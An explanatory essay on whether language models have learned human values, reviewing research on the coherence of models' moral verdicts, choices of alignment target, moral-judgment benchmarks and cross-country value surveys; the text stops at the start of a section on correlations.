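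*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* argues that a system can't be aligned to any set of principles unless its verdicts are coherent. Verdicts are coherent if they stay the same while the morally relevant features of a situation do, and respond when those features change in ways that matter. Without this coherence, good behaviour in one test may not carry over to a reworded version. None of the nine models tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, met the paper's conditions in all three simulated jobs.

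The paper offers two possible explanations for the effect of wording and leaves open which is right. The model may have an underlying policy that the wording partly obscures, in which case training it to ignore irrelevant wording could help. Or it may have no underlying policy, because a network that predicts the next word inherently responds to wording. Then developers could only restrict where and how they use the model, and an engineer who wanted to make its verdicts a system's goal would have no single set of verdicts to use.

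A model may also have several value concepts, and the wording of a question may determine which one it uses. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Haas and colleagues say that models can answer from incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint, and count this among the main obstacles to evaluating moral competence. If so, averaging a model's answers over many wordings would blend several standpoints into one that the model never takes, rather than remove noise.

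A test can create the preference it is meant to measure. In an earlier study, researchers made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found a similar ranking when they gave GPT-4o a scale with no neutral option, but when they added "no preference", it chose that in every comparison. They take this as evidence that a model's apparent preferences come largely from how researchers ask. However, a person who sincerely claims to have no favourites may still show a bias when forced to choose, and post-training may have taught GPT-4o that neutrality is the acceptable answer. The experiment shows that the ranking depends on the format, but not which format better predicts how the model would act.

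People's answers also depend on wording, and hardly anyone concludes that people have no values. Economists have long worked with such answers, for example when they ask households how much cleaner rivers are worth to them. There is no market price to compare the answers with, so economists check whether the answers are consistent with each other. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) applies this check to six language models. Each model advised a household of four on whether to vote for a water-quality programme that would cost between $20 and $3,000 a year for five years. If the advice is consistent, support should fall as the cost rises, and a larger improvement should be worth at least as much as a smaller one that it includes.

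Claude Haiku 4.5 failed badly. In the first round, it advised a household with an income of $75,000 to vote yes all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000. But when the researchers asked for the highest tax worth paying at an income of $100,000, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. This inconsistency makes it hard to say what value the model places on clean water. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest models in the study, passed every test of this kind that the researchers could score.

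This is one survey about one good, but it counts against the view that language models are inherently incoherent. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) also counts against it, because rewording the prompts changed models' decisions in concrete scenarios much less than it changed their answers to a values questionnaire. Some of the instability may therefore come from questionnaires.

Alexander and Kling note that a model could still pass the coherence tests by applying a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income. At an income of $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5 valued the improvements at about four times the average that people gave, and GPT-5.6 Terra at about six times. The tests don't show whether the models or the people were nearer the truth.

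### When opinion is wrong

In many past societies, most people whose opinions survive in writing accepted slavery. A model trained on that writing could have described prevailing opinion accurately, but a system that took the description as its goal would have defended slavery. Gabriel argues that what people do or believe can't by itself settle what anyone ought to do, because people can be mistaken. Opinions also change, so a system that kept the concept it learned from today's text would keep today's mistakes.

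Gabriel distinguishes six things that an AI system could align with. Suppose a man has promised his family that he will stop gambling, but tells his AI assistant to bet the rent money on a horse. A system aligned with his *instructions* or his *intentions* would place the bet. These two differ when people say something other than what they mean, as King Midas did when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. A system aligned with the man's *revealed preferences*, meaning those his behaviour shows, would also place the bet if he gambles every week. A system aligned with his *informed preferences* would act on what he would want if he were rational and knew the odds. A system aligned with his *interests* would keep the rent money safe. A system aligned with moral *values* would also consider his promise and the family who might lose their home.

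People write about all six, so a model can learn about each, but "what people value" doesn't specify which one a system should use.

People misreport their values, but using their revealed preferences instead has other problems. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) points out that behaviour mixes values with impulse, social pressure and addiction, and that a ranking of choices can't separate them. Gabriel argues that people who have had few opportunities may learn to want little, so a system that satisfied their preferences would preserve the deprivation that shaped them. Some people also want to harm other people or control how others live.

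*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that preferences are the wrong target. It argues that each system should be aligned with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. Gabriel also looks for a fair procedure. He argues that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else of it, so building it into powerful machines would mean imposing it on people who did not accept it. He therefore disagrees with critics who only want systems to track moral truth more closely.

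### Idealised values

A defender of the learned concept can answer the slavery example by aiming at what people would value after more thought. The best-known proposal of this kind is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI system that would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought more quickly and had characters closer to the ones they aspire to. The system would do this for humanity as a whole and look for the desires that converge. A slaveholder's actual opinion would then count for little if he would have given it up after learning more.

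The proposal addresses disagreement as well as error, because the system acts only where most people's idealised wishes coincide. It is unknown how often they would. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that nearly everyone would agree on not wanting an AI system to turn them into paperclips, but might agree on much less beyond that. It also recommends the proposal only for developers who are extremely confident they can align a system with a complicated target.

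Gabriel, following David Hume, doubts that information and clear thinking are enough, because a well-informed and perfectly logical person can still want to hurt people. Requiring that idealised people also be good would solve this, but someone would then have to define "good". Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, objects that people can't forever try to approximate the selves they would become under ideal conditions, because they also have to create themselves, often in the present. If he is right, some questions about a person's values have no answer for a model to discover until the person chooses.

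Idealised values are also much harder to test for than actual ones, because researchers can survey people about what they value now but not about what they would value after long reflection. If a model's answer differs from the public's, its defenders can claim that the answer is closer to people's idealised values, and critics have no survey to show that it is wrong.

### How much agreement is enough?

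People who disagree about an elderly mother or a hospital bed can still agree widely on basics. Gabriel discusses human rights as a possible source of shared principles, since people in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions support them for different reasons. Agreement is strongest on prohibitions, such as those against violence. Rights to goods such as health care would give a system more guidance about what to pursue, but fewer people accept them. Broad principles can also hide disputes. A review that Gabriel cites found that 84 AI ethics documents were converging on principles such as fairness and privacy but differed substantially over what those principles meant. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa and South America were under-represented.

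Agreement on prohibitions may be enough for what Gabriel calls *minimalist* alignment, which ties a system to some plausible set of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes. *Maximalist* alignment aims for the best set of values. A model can recognise that killing everyone would be bad without settling the ethics of elder care, so a concept that is partial and wrong about many things might still prevent a catastrophe.

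Whether this reply works depends on how developers use the concept. If they use it to veto plans, it only has to be right about plans that nearly everyone would reject. If they make it a system's goal, the system will look for whatever scores highest, and Gabriel warns that the best outcome by an "almost" right measure could be disastrous by the true one. The reply also does little to address instability, because a veto is unreliable if the model rejects a catastrophic plan under one description and approves it under another.

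### Evidence for each objection

If the problem is that people's values differ, models should match people well on questions where nearly everyone agrees and less well where opinion is divided. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports this pattern for moral dilemmas. Training a model to match one group more closely should also make it match groups that disagree with that group less closely, and greater capability alone shouldn't remove this conflict.

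If models have no settled concept of human values, irrelevant changes in wording should alter their verdicts, often by more than the differences that researchers want to measure. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) proposes checking for this in cultural values by separating the variation due to chance and wording from the variation between models. Newer models could help to decide between the two explanations in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, which are that wording only obscures an underlying policy or that there is no such policy. If there is a policy, verdicts should become steadier as training improves, and a model's average verdict over many wordings should predict its verdict under a new one. If there isn't, steadiness on one set of cases shouldn't carry over to others.

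The objection that opinion is the wrong target is harder to test, because it could hold even if a model scored perfectly on every survey. If it is right, a model that matches people's first answers should match their later answers less well, after they have learned more and heard from people who disagree. Researchers could check this by surveying the same people before and after they deliberate.

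## Do models judge moral cases as people do?

Optimists expect models to judge ordinary moral cases about as well as people do, while critics expect models to match people less closely on cases where people disagree with each other. Researchers can check both predictions by giving models and people the same cases, but the first large test left out almost all the cases that people disagree about.

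### The first benchmarks

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, wrote most of the examples, and other workers relabelled them as a check. In the commonsense part, a model reads a first-person story and decides whether the narrator clearly did something wrong. In the virtue part, it decides whether a character trait fits what someone did. For example, a man who holds a lift door for a stranger is polite, but not shy or fearful.

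The researchers deliberately excluded dilemmas. They discarded scenarios on which workers disagreed, avoided topics such as mercy killing, and used long stories from a Reddit forum only if at least 100 people had voted on them and at least 95% had agreed. The labels came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Annotators in India matched 93.9% of the commonsense labels, so they disagreed with a few even on these clear cases.

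The models of 2020 did badly on a five-part test of moral judgment. The best, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0% after training on thousands of examples, and 47.9% on a harder version with fewer superficial clues. GPT-3, given only a few examples in its prompt, averaged 39.3% on the standard version. Random guessing would have scored 24.2%, because three of the five parts give credit only when a model gets a whole group of related examples right. Another model, RoBERTa-large, learned to score how pleasant situations are. It rated winning $100,000 as more pleasant than winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a severe car accident. A system designed to maximize those scores would have been dangerous, even though the model ranked about 80% of the standard test pairs correctly.

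Later scores depend heavily on which part of ETHICS researchers use. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) tested models on a small set of brief commonsense cases with several prompts. With its best prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 95%, Claude Sonnet 4 94% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 93%. But *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports only 67.4% for GPT-5, a newer model, on 400 items from several parts of ETHICS. GPT-5 scored 98.8% on another collection, Moral Stories, so it is unlikely to have lacked basic moral knowledge. The labels in ETHICS may explain some of the low score. In the virtue part, 88.3% of the items had the same correct answer, and a program that always gave that answer would have beaten every model in the study. A model that found several traits plausible for one act would lose marks there, even if most people agreed with it.

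Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) tried to teach a language model moral judgment directly. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, they trained the model, Delphi, on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday situations. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On examples it had not seen, its judgments were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3. The public sent the online demo more than four million queries, and the responses showed biases and inconsistencies as well as good answers. The team revisited the experiment in 2025.

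Jiang and colleagues concluded that AI systems need explicit moral teaching. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, observe that general pretraining and ordinary post-training were enough for at least some kinds of moral reasoning. The later ETHICS scores support Zhu and Lazar, since nobody built GPT-4.1 as a moral judge. This is evidence for the optimists' claim that a model picks up much of what people value while learning to do other things.

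*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reintroduced ambiguous cases. Its survey, MoralChoice, has 687 scenarios with one clearly better action, such as a driver who can either wait for a pedestrian or accelerate into them. Another 680 have no clearly better action, such as one in which a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to die. Labels record which rules, such as "do not kill", each action would break. The researchers put every scenario to 28 models in six question formats, sampled several answers to each, and averaged the results.

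Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. That was an advance on 2020, when three trained models could barely distinguish stories that had split Reddit voters from stories that hadn't. But some models in MoralChoice were uncertain even in clear cases, partly because of the question format, and a few of the most capable, including GPT-4 and an early Claude, strongly favored one action in ambiguous cases and tended to favor the same one. MoralChoice surveys models, not people, so it can show that a model is uncertain about a mother's request, but not whether its answers split in the same proportions as the public's.

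### Moral advice and moral labels

People often prefer a model's moral writing to a person's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), readers rated a language model's evaluations of bad behaviour above people's, although they could also tell the two apart. The model's advantage was larger for acts that directly harmed someone than for breaches of social convention. The researchers suspected that the task was too easy and suggested comparing models with people trained in ethics.

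In a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues, American readers rated moral advice from GPT-4o slightly above advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column written by a professional philosopher. Zhu and Lazar cite the study as evidence that a model can rival an expert in *perceived* moral expertise. The word "perceived" matters because fluent, balanced advice can impress readers even when it is wrong. The comparison may also favor the chatbot, because its developers train it to produce answers that people rate highly, while a columnist writes to interest a newspaper's audience.

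*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) scores answers on 14 criteria from three ethical traditions. On average, people scored 74.5 out of 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83.1 and GPT-5 scored 89.2. The gap between people and GPT-5 was widest on practical wisdom, where people scored 58.8 and GPT-5 scored 79.4. These results suggest that models write good moral analysis, but they don't show that models judge as people do. A model that scored far above people on every criterion would presumably judge some cases differently.

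A large comparison from 2025 tested how well models recognize moral content in text, rather than how well they give moral advice. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick identified the moral dimensions in more than 100,000 texts from social networks, news and forums, for which nearly 700 people had already supplied more than 250,000 annotations. Researchers usually treat the majority label as correct when annotators disagree, but this study used a statistical model that treated disagreement as information about how uncertain the right label was. The models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators on balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to texts with and without a moral dimension. They also missed far fewer moral passages than people did.

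This is good evidence that models can recognise moral language, and with so many annotators, a few careless ones are unlikely to have set the standard. But recognising that a post appeals to loyalty is easier than deciding whether the loyalty was misplaced, and people who agree on the first can disagree on the second.

### When people are divided

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compares verdicts on dilemmas that people disagree about. Russo, Nozza and two colleagues collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts drew 684,360 direct replies, which typically gave a verdict and a reason for it.

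Using Reddit creates two problems. Models train on huge amounts of it, so they might repeat the replies from memory, and they tend to side with whoever tells the story. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma without the forum's framing. They asked the same model three times whether each retelling still resembled a post from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged. To check that the retellings preserved the facts, they gave one group of people the originals and another the retellings, and asked both about the narrator, the issue and the disputed act. The groups' answers agreed 86–92% of the time.

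The final dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. The precautions make simple recall less likely, but a model could still recognise a story with the forum's style removed. The researchers accept that no filter removes this risk entirely. The 7.2% of dilemmas that were kept may also differ from those people usually bring to the forum.

The team tested ten models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral, Llama, DBRX and Qwen families, including GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini. Each model judged each dilemma as many times as people had judged it. The team then calculated the difference between the share of people who found the behaviour acceptable and the share of times the model judged it acceptable.

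Suppose 100 people consider a woman who can afford to pay for her brother's graduate school but refuses because she has two children to support. Sixty say she is in the right and 40 say she is in the wrong. A model given the case 100 times answers "in the right" every time. Its answer always matches the majority's, so its majority accuracy is 100%. But only 60% of the people say she is in the right, compared with 100% of the model's answers, so the gap is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. A second model that answered "in the right" 55 times out of 100 would have a gap of only 0.05, although it would match the majority only 55% of the time. Someone who asked the first model for advice would get a verdict that 40% of people reject, and might not be told that anyone disagrees.

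On the real dilemmas, the GPT models had the smallest average gap among single models, at 0.25, followed by the Claude models at 0.28. A "council" that combined answers from all the models had a gap of 0.22. The models agreed closely with people when at least 90% of people gave the same verdict. When people divided almost evenly, the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.3 for the council, and even the best models often gave one verdict almost every time. Telling a model to answer as a forum member of a particular age and gender did not produce a smaller gap than asking the GPT models directly.

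Part of this pattern would appear even if the models understood every case equally well. A model that always sides with the majority has a gap equal to the size of the minority, which is 0.05 when people split 95 to 5 and 0.45 when they split 55 to 45. Sampling also widens the gap in contested cases. If two groups of 32 people came from the same evenly divided public, their shares would differ by about 0.1 on average. A gap of 0.34 is well above that, so the models did fail to reproduce people's disagreement, but the increase isn't in itself evidence that they understand contested cases less well.

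Another limitation is that the researchers sampled each model's own verdicts but didn't ask it what share of people would approve, though this would have been easy to ask. A model that always approved of the woman might still have predicted that 40% of people wouldn't. Its concept of human values would then include the disagreement even though its verdicts didn't show it, which is a smaller fault than leaving the disagreement out of the concept.

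Models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. The researchers used software and human reviewers to sort 3,783 different expressions of value into 60 values, such as honesty, care and freedom. Models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Nine values appear in both top tens, so the models were repeating familiar considerations, above all autonomy, which accounted for 22.3% of their mentions and 5.5% of people's. People mentioned inclusivity 41% more often than models did, and convenience 19% more often.

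This comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage because it sets ten of them against thousands of people. Any one person probably returns to a few favourite values, and the variety comes from having so many people reply. Still, chatbots advise millions of people, so a habit that would be harmless in one adviser can narrow what much of the public hears. The human replies are also biased, because they come from one English-speaking forum whose members enjoy judging strangers.

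### Prompting for a spread of values

The same team tried to close the gap with Dynamic Moral Profiling. The researchers count how often people appeal to each of the 60 values when they discuss a given topic. For a new dilemma on that topic, they use those frequencies to draw a random profile, usually of about three weighted values. A profile for a family dispute might put most weight on responsibility and less on honesty and harmony. The model judges the dilemma by that profile. The researchers repeat this with new profiles until they have as many model answers as human judgments. The profiles don't include the verdict people preferred.

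Profiling reduced the average gap from the council's 22 percentage points to 8. On the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5, which is about as small as sampling noise allows. Profiling worked less well on 300 dilemmas that the researchers had not used to build their list of values, where it cut the gap from 24 points to 11. The models' ten most-mentioned values made up 51.3% of their value mentions, down from 81.6%. Profiles built from the few categories in moral foundations theory gave no improvement, so the detail in the longer list seems to matter.

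These results suggest that the models could already work out what someone who cared mainly about loyalty, or mainly about honesty, would say about a case. By default, they did not combine these views in the right proportions. That is encouraging for optimists, since the proportions are easier to supply than an understanding of loyalty. However, the researchers had to get the proportions from people's own explanations, and those for this forum would not necessarily suit a village council or a hospital ethics board.

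A person asking for advice normally sees one answer, so the team also made a version that combines several profiles into a single reply. One hundred people compared these replies with ordinary ones. They found the combined replies noticeably more pluralistic and about as clear and useful, but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. With such a small margin, developers who train models on users' preferences would have little reason to present more sides of a question.

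### Scoring the reasoning

A model could give the popular verdict for a bad reason. It might condemn a lie because stories about lying usually end badly for the liar, and then approve of a harmful lie in a story where nobody finds out. *MoReBench* (2025) looks for such problems by scoring the steps of a model's reasoning and accepting either conclusion.

The benchmark has 1,000 dilemmas, some about advising people and some about an AI system acting alone. Fifty-three experts, most of them with doctorates, wrote a total of 23,018 criteria for what good reasoning about these cases should include or avoid, and gave each a weight from −3 to +3. Another AI model, GPT-oss-120b, determines which criteria a piece of reasoning meets. To check the criteria, experts wrote pairs of high-quality analyses that argued for opposite conclusions about the same case. The two sides scored 0.53 and 0.55, which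 suggests that the criteria treat opposing conclusions fairly. However, these analyses, of about 500 words each, fell far short of the full mark of 1.

The researchers mainly scored the thinking that models produce before they answer. On average across the 14 models in the results table, this thinking met 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations logically. (The paper's text gives lower averages, 77.5% and 41.5%.) In one dilemma about AI chess tutors, Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't consider that students who relied on the tutor might think less for themselves and so play worse in an upcoming tournament. Models' scores had almost no relation to their results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Models scored higher when reasoning within Kantian and utilitarian frameworks (about 65%) than within virtue ethics or contractarianism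 (57–58%).

The difference between the two averages is hard to interpret, because a model can avoid harmful advice by giving hardly any advice, but it has to write something good to get credit for weighing considerations. The rankings of models are also unreliable, because companies such as Google and OpenAI usually release only a summary of a model's thinking, which leaves things out. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 26.9% of the logical criteria in its visible thinking, one of the lowest results. But when Zhu and Lazar rescored models' final answers against the same experts' criteria, it came first out of 13 models, with 75.1%.

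Zhu and Lazar think the benchmark makes models look worse than they are. The philosophers had listed everything that an analysis should consider, while the models had only written an analysis. So Zhu and Lazar asked models to write criteria for 100 of the cases, as the philosophers had. Claude Opus 4.6's criteria covered 89.0% of what the philosophers had listed, GPT-5.4's covered 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's covered 83.6%. The same models had scored between 68.2% and 71.9% in their open-ended answers. The models could therefore list considerations that they had left out of those answers.

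They also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were too specific. The philosophers were told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but some criteria required a particular phrasing or combined two demands. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the criteria broke this rule and proposed new versions, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed. With the rewritten criteria, the average score for 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%.

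The first argument is persuasive, since leaving a consideration out of an answer is weak evidence that a model doesn't know about it. The second is harder to assess. AI models chose which criteria to loosen, rewrote them and graded the results, and looser criteria raise anyone's score. But the experts' analyses had also lost many marks under the original criteria, so some of those criteria probably were too demanding.

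The high scores of small models raise a further doubt. Llama 3.2 3B covered 81.2% of the philosophers' considerations, and Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0% after the rewriting, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9%. Either this kind of moral reasoning requires little general ability, or the test now mostly rewards naming standard considerations. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that their method doesn't check whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasons.

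### Spotting the facts that matter

Kilov and colleagues object that most tests pick out the relevant facts in advance. They ran two experiments to find out how much this helps models. The first used 12 dilemmas from published collections. GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 each answered questions that tested the five skills in the team's method, from finding the morally relevant features to noticing missing information. Members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers picked the best human response to each dilemma. Then 590 other people compared the responses in pairs.

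No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five skills, and several did better. GPT-4o was the best at finding relevant features. According to the statistical model the researchers fitted to the comparisons, GPT-4o's response would beat the human one about 58% of the time.

For the second experiment, the researchers took 12 stories from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded words and mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Instead of saying "Maria stole the money", for example, such a story might mention a transfer between two accounts among details about the weather and her lunch, leaving the reader to notice the theft. On these stories, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would beat the public's response at finding relevant features only about 41% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash about 45% and DeepSeek V3 about 47%. The other three models did about as well as people at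 this task. No model differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a clear conclusion.

The drop was modest, and the change of stories may not explain all of it, because most of the judges in the first experiment lived in the United States or Canada and most in the second lived in Britain. The human responses were also the best of several, so the models were compared with better responses than an average person would give. But the result fits the suspicion that published dilemmas make models look better than they are, either because models have seen them before or because the stories highlight the facts that matter. An AI system working in an office would get its facts from emails and spreadsheets, which seldom highlight the important ones.

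Kilov and colleagues also included responses from professional moral philosophers, and the judges rated them no higher than the public's. Perhaps philosophers are no better at everyday dilemmas. Ordinary readers may also be unable to recognise better moral reasoning. If so, their preference for GPT-4o over The Ethicist is better evidence of what they like to read than of which advice was sounder.

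### Performance and competence

Haas and colleagues describe similar difficulties in their roadmap for testing moral competence, published in *Nature* in February 2026. In an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, objects to the claim that models have moral expertise because, in his view, no test yet exists that could establish it. Models have been trained on the standard dilemmas and commentary on them, so a good answer may be a copy of someone else's. Haas and colleagues therefore want to use cases that few people have written about, such as an unlikely family relationship created by artificial insemination.

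They also propose changing the facts of a case one at a time. For example, a competent judge would usually condemn lying to a spouse, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. Changing the day of the lie from Monday to Tuesday shouldn't affect the verdict. They would vary the wording and format of the questions too, and develop separate tests for different cultures. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though he says future ones might be.

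How much this matters depends on how the learned concept will be used. Someone who only wants to predict a survey needs only good performance on similar questions. A developer who wants to make the concept a system's goal needs it to work in situations no survey has covered, where the reasons behind past answers are the best guide to future ones. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out, one could reserve the term "competence" for agents with motivation, responsibility and concern for others, but a model could lack all of these and still have an accurate concept of what people value.

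Published scores lag behind the models in current use. The newest models in the comparisons above, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, date from early 2026. None of the comparisons covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Some methods also don't work on the latest systems. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether a model's priorities are transitive, meaning that if it ranks honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience, it also ranks honesty above obedience. The test needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its next word, so the researchers had to leave out Claude, for which they aren't available, and run GPT-5.2 and four other models without their reasoning modes.

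*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) includes recent models. In October 2026, its researchers had Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller Claude models answer survey questions about motives in the role of many different people. The general finding in its title also draws on older models. The paper covers how models portray people rather than how they judge them, but a judge who expects too little malice will misread cases that depend on why someone acted.

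### A test that could settle the question

A decisive test would combine methods that researchers have mostly used separately. It would use unpublished stories, told in neutral words, with the important facts scattered among trivial ones. For each story, researchers could ask 200 people from a chosen population for a verdict and their reasons, then divide them at random into two groups of 100. If that population were evenly split, the two groups' approval rates would differ by about 6 percentage points on average by chance. A model whose estimate came that close to a group's approval rate would predict it as well as another 100 people would.

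The model would give its own verdict and, separately, predict what share of people would approve. The researchers would then change one fact at a time and ask new groups of people about each version. If approval of a lie rose from 20% to 85% when people were told that it kept a surprise party secret, the model's prediction should rise by about as much. The prediction should hardly change if the lie were told on Tuesday instead of Monday.

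Optimists would have a very strong case if a model accurately predicted people's judgments of the stories that divided them most. Critics would have one if its predictions were accurate only for stories with an obvious answer, or if they changed with facts that didn't affect people's judgments. The result could also be mixed. A model might correctly predict a 60–40 split but give the majority's verdict every time when asked for its own. It would then have accurate knowledge of how people judge, and its developers would have to decide whether they wanted it to always give the same verdict.

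## Which countries' values do models match?

Most of the moral judgments that researchers have compared with models' verdicts came from English speakers, so a good score on them is little evidence of how well a model understands people in Cairo or Lagos. To compare countries, researchers mostly use the World Values Survey (WVS), which since 1981 has asked people in more than 100 countries about family, religion, politics, and right and wrong.

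### Turning a survey question into a test

One World Values Survey item states that men have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, and asks people how much they agree. Researchers who put this item to a model without mentioning a country get the model's default answer. Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026) points out that they need a new or guest account for this, because a chatbot may tailor its replies to a user's earlier conversations.

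In persona prompting, researchers tell the model to answer as a member of a group, for example "as an average citizen of Morocco". With a forecasting prompt, they ask it to predict how someone from Morocco would answer. They can also ask the question in Arabic without naming a country, or mention that the user is Moroccan and see whether the answer changes.

Moroccans' survey answers are the obvious standard for judging a model's prediction of how Moroccans would answer. They are a less obvious standard for the model's default answer, since a model asked for its own opinion has no particular reason to agree with Moroccans rather than Swedes. But Moroccan users get that default answer if nothing in the conversation shows where they live.

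The choice of score also affects how accurate a model looks. Many studies report the correlation between a model's estimates and the survey averages, which can be high even when the estimates for some countries are far off. The made-up figures below show how acceptable people in five countries find divorce, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), alongside a model's estimates.

| Country | People's average | Model's estimate | Error |
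|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| B | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| C | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| E | 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

The model ranks all five countries correctly, with a correlation of 0.98, but it describes country E, where almost everyone condemns divorce, as having fairly mixed views. People who rely on the model in countries A and B would not notice anything wrong.

### Early results

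Durmus and colleagues (2023) built GlobalOpinionQA from questions in the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center surveys. They compared models' answers with those of people in different countries, and also asked the models how someone from a given country would respond. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) cites Durmus and colleagues' finding that naming a country can lead models to give stereotyped justifications. A model's answers could therefore move closer to a country's average because the model is relying on stereotypes.

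The cultural psychologist Mohammad Atari and colleagues wrote *Which Humans?* in response to claims that language models resemble humans. They found that models' performance on psychological tasks was most like that of people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies. The more a population differed culturally from those societies, the less the models resembled it. The correlation was −0.70, so cultural distance accounted for about half of the variation in resemblance.

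*Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT models with survey data from 107 countries. By default, the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking the models to answer as an average person from each country brought their answers closer to the survey data for 71–81% of countries.

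### Default answers today

*The Economist* repeated the exercise in June 2026 with 25 models. It used the survey's cultural map, which places countries along two axes. The first runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which include tolerance of minorities and concern for civil rights and the environment. The second runs from traditional values, centred on religion and family, to secular values.

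According to Il Post, all but one of the models were in the self-expression half of the map. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash scored even higher on self-expression than Sweden, the highest-scoring country. Since one developer is American and the other Chinese, a developer's nationality is a poor guide to where its model will fall, although Chinese models often repeat their government's position on Taiwan's independence. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* adds that the questions were in English and that the GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country.

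The exception was Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1931. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026) quotes the magazine's report that Talkie rated God as extremely important, described itself as "very proud to be a citizen of Great Britain", and expressed stronger support for law and order than any of the leading models. Talkie was still less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa, whose values no model in the test reflected.

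A model can be "beyond Sweden" on the map and still be within the human range, because the map compares individual models with national averages. Sweden's average combines devout and secular people, so many Swedes are also beyond it. A model that gives consistently secular and tolerant answers could resemble one of them. To find out whether models fall outside the human range, researchers need to compare them with individual people or with the whole spread of a country's answers.

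*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made such a comparison with 106 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers put 150,000 queries to each model, then scored the responses, along with the answers of about 95,000 WVS respondents, on ten basic values such as tradition, power and self-direction. They represented each model and each country as a cloud of points and measured the distance between clouds, accounting for both their centres and their spread.

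Most models were further from their closest country than the two most distant countries were from each other (0.484). About 92% of the gap, measured in squared distance, came from where the answers were centred rather than how spread out they were. Models' answers also varied less than people's. Of 21 representative models, 11 had a smaller spread than the least varied national group.

These distances may be somewhat inflated because the people answered survey questions, while the models responded to 625 scenarios that the researchers designed. The small spread is easier to believe, since it fits the narrow range of reasons that models gave in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. If both findings hold, models' default values are closer to those of Western countries than to those of other countries, but do not really match any country's values.

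### High correlations and what they hide

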